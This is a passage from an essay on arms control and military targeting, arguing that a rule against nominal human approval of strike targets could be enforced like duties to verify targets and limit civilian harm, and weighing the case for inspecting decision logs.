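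These bans are easier to uphold than an actual-role test would be. A surgeon may recognise the wound from a banned bullet, but the rubble of a building looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour or for five seconds. Armies probably also lose less by forgoing blinding lasers than they would by slowing their strikes.

The duties to verify targets and to refuse excessive civilian harm are a closer comparison. They also concern how someone reached a decision, which outsiders can seldom observe directly, yet they still bind commanders. Armed forces teach them, write them into orders and employ lawyers to apply them, and an officer who objects to an unlawful order can point to them. A rule against nominal approval could work the same way. It would give a reviewer with 90 targets and two hours a specific reason to ask for more staff.

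Whether this is enough depends partly on the rule's purpose. Altmann argues that arms control needs verification because a state that fears secret cheating has a motive to cheat first. That applies to a limit on tempo if one side believes its opponent will gain a decisive advantage by ignoring it. A rule that protects civilians is different, because the duty to spare them does not lapse when the enemy breaks it. Altmann also warns that governments unwilling to argue openly against a treaty have sometimes cited poor verifiability as a pretext.

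A rule without inspection also relies on each force to judge itself correctly, and a force can misjudge itself without intending to cheat. Most of the British employers believed that a human was making the decision, and the regulator discovered otherwise only by examining what the managers did. A military could make the same honest mistake, which is a reason to give national inspectors access to the logs even if foreign inspectors never see them.
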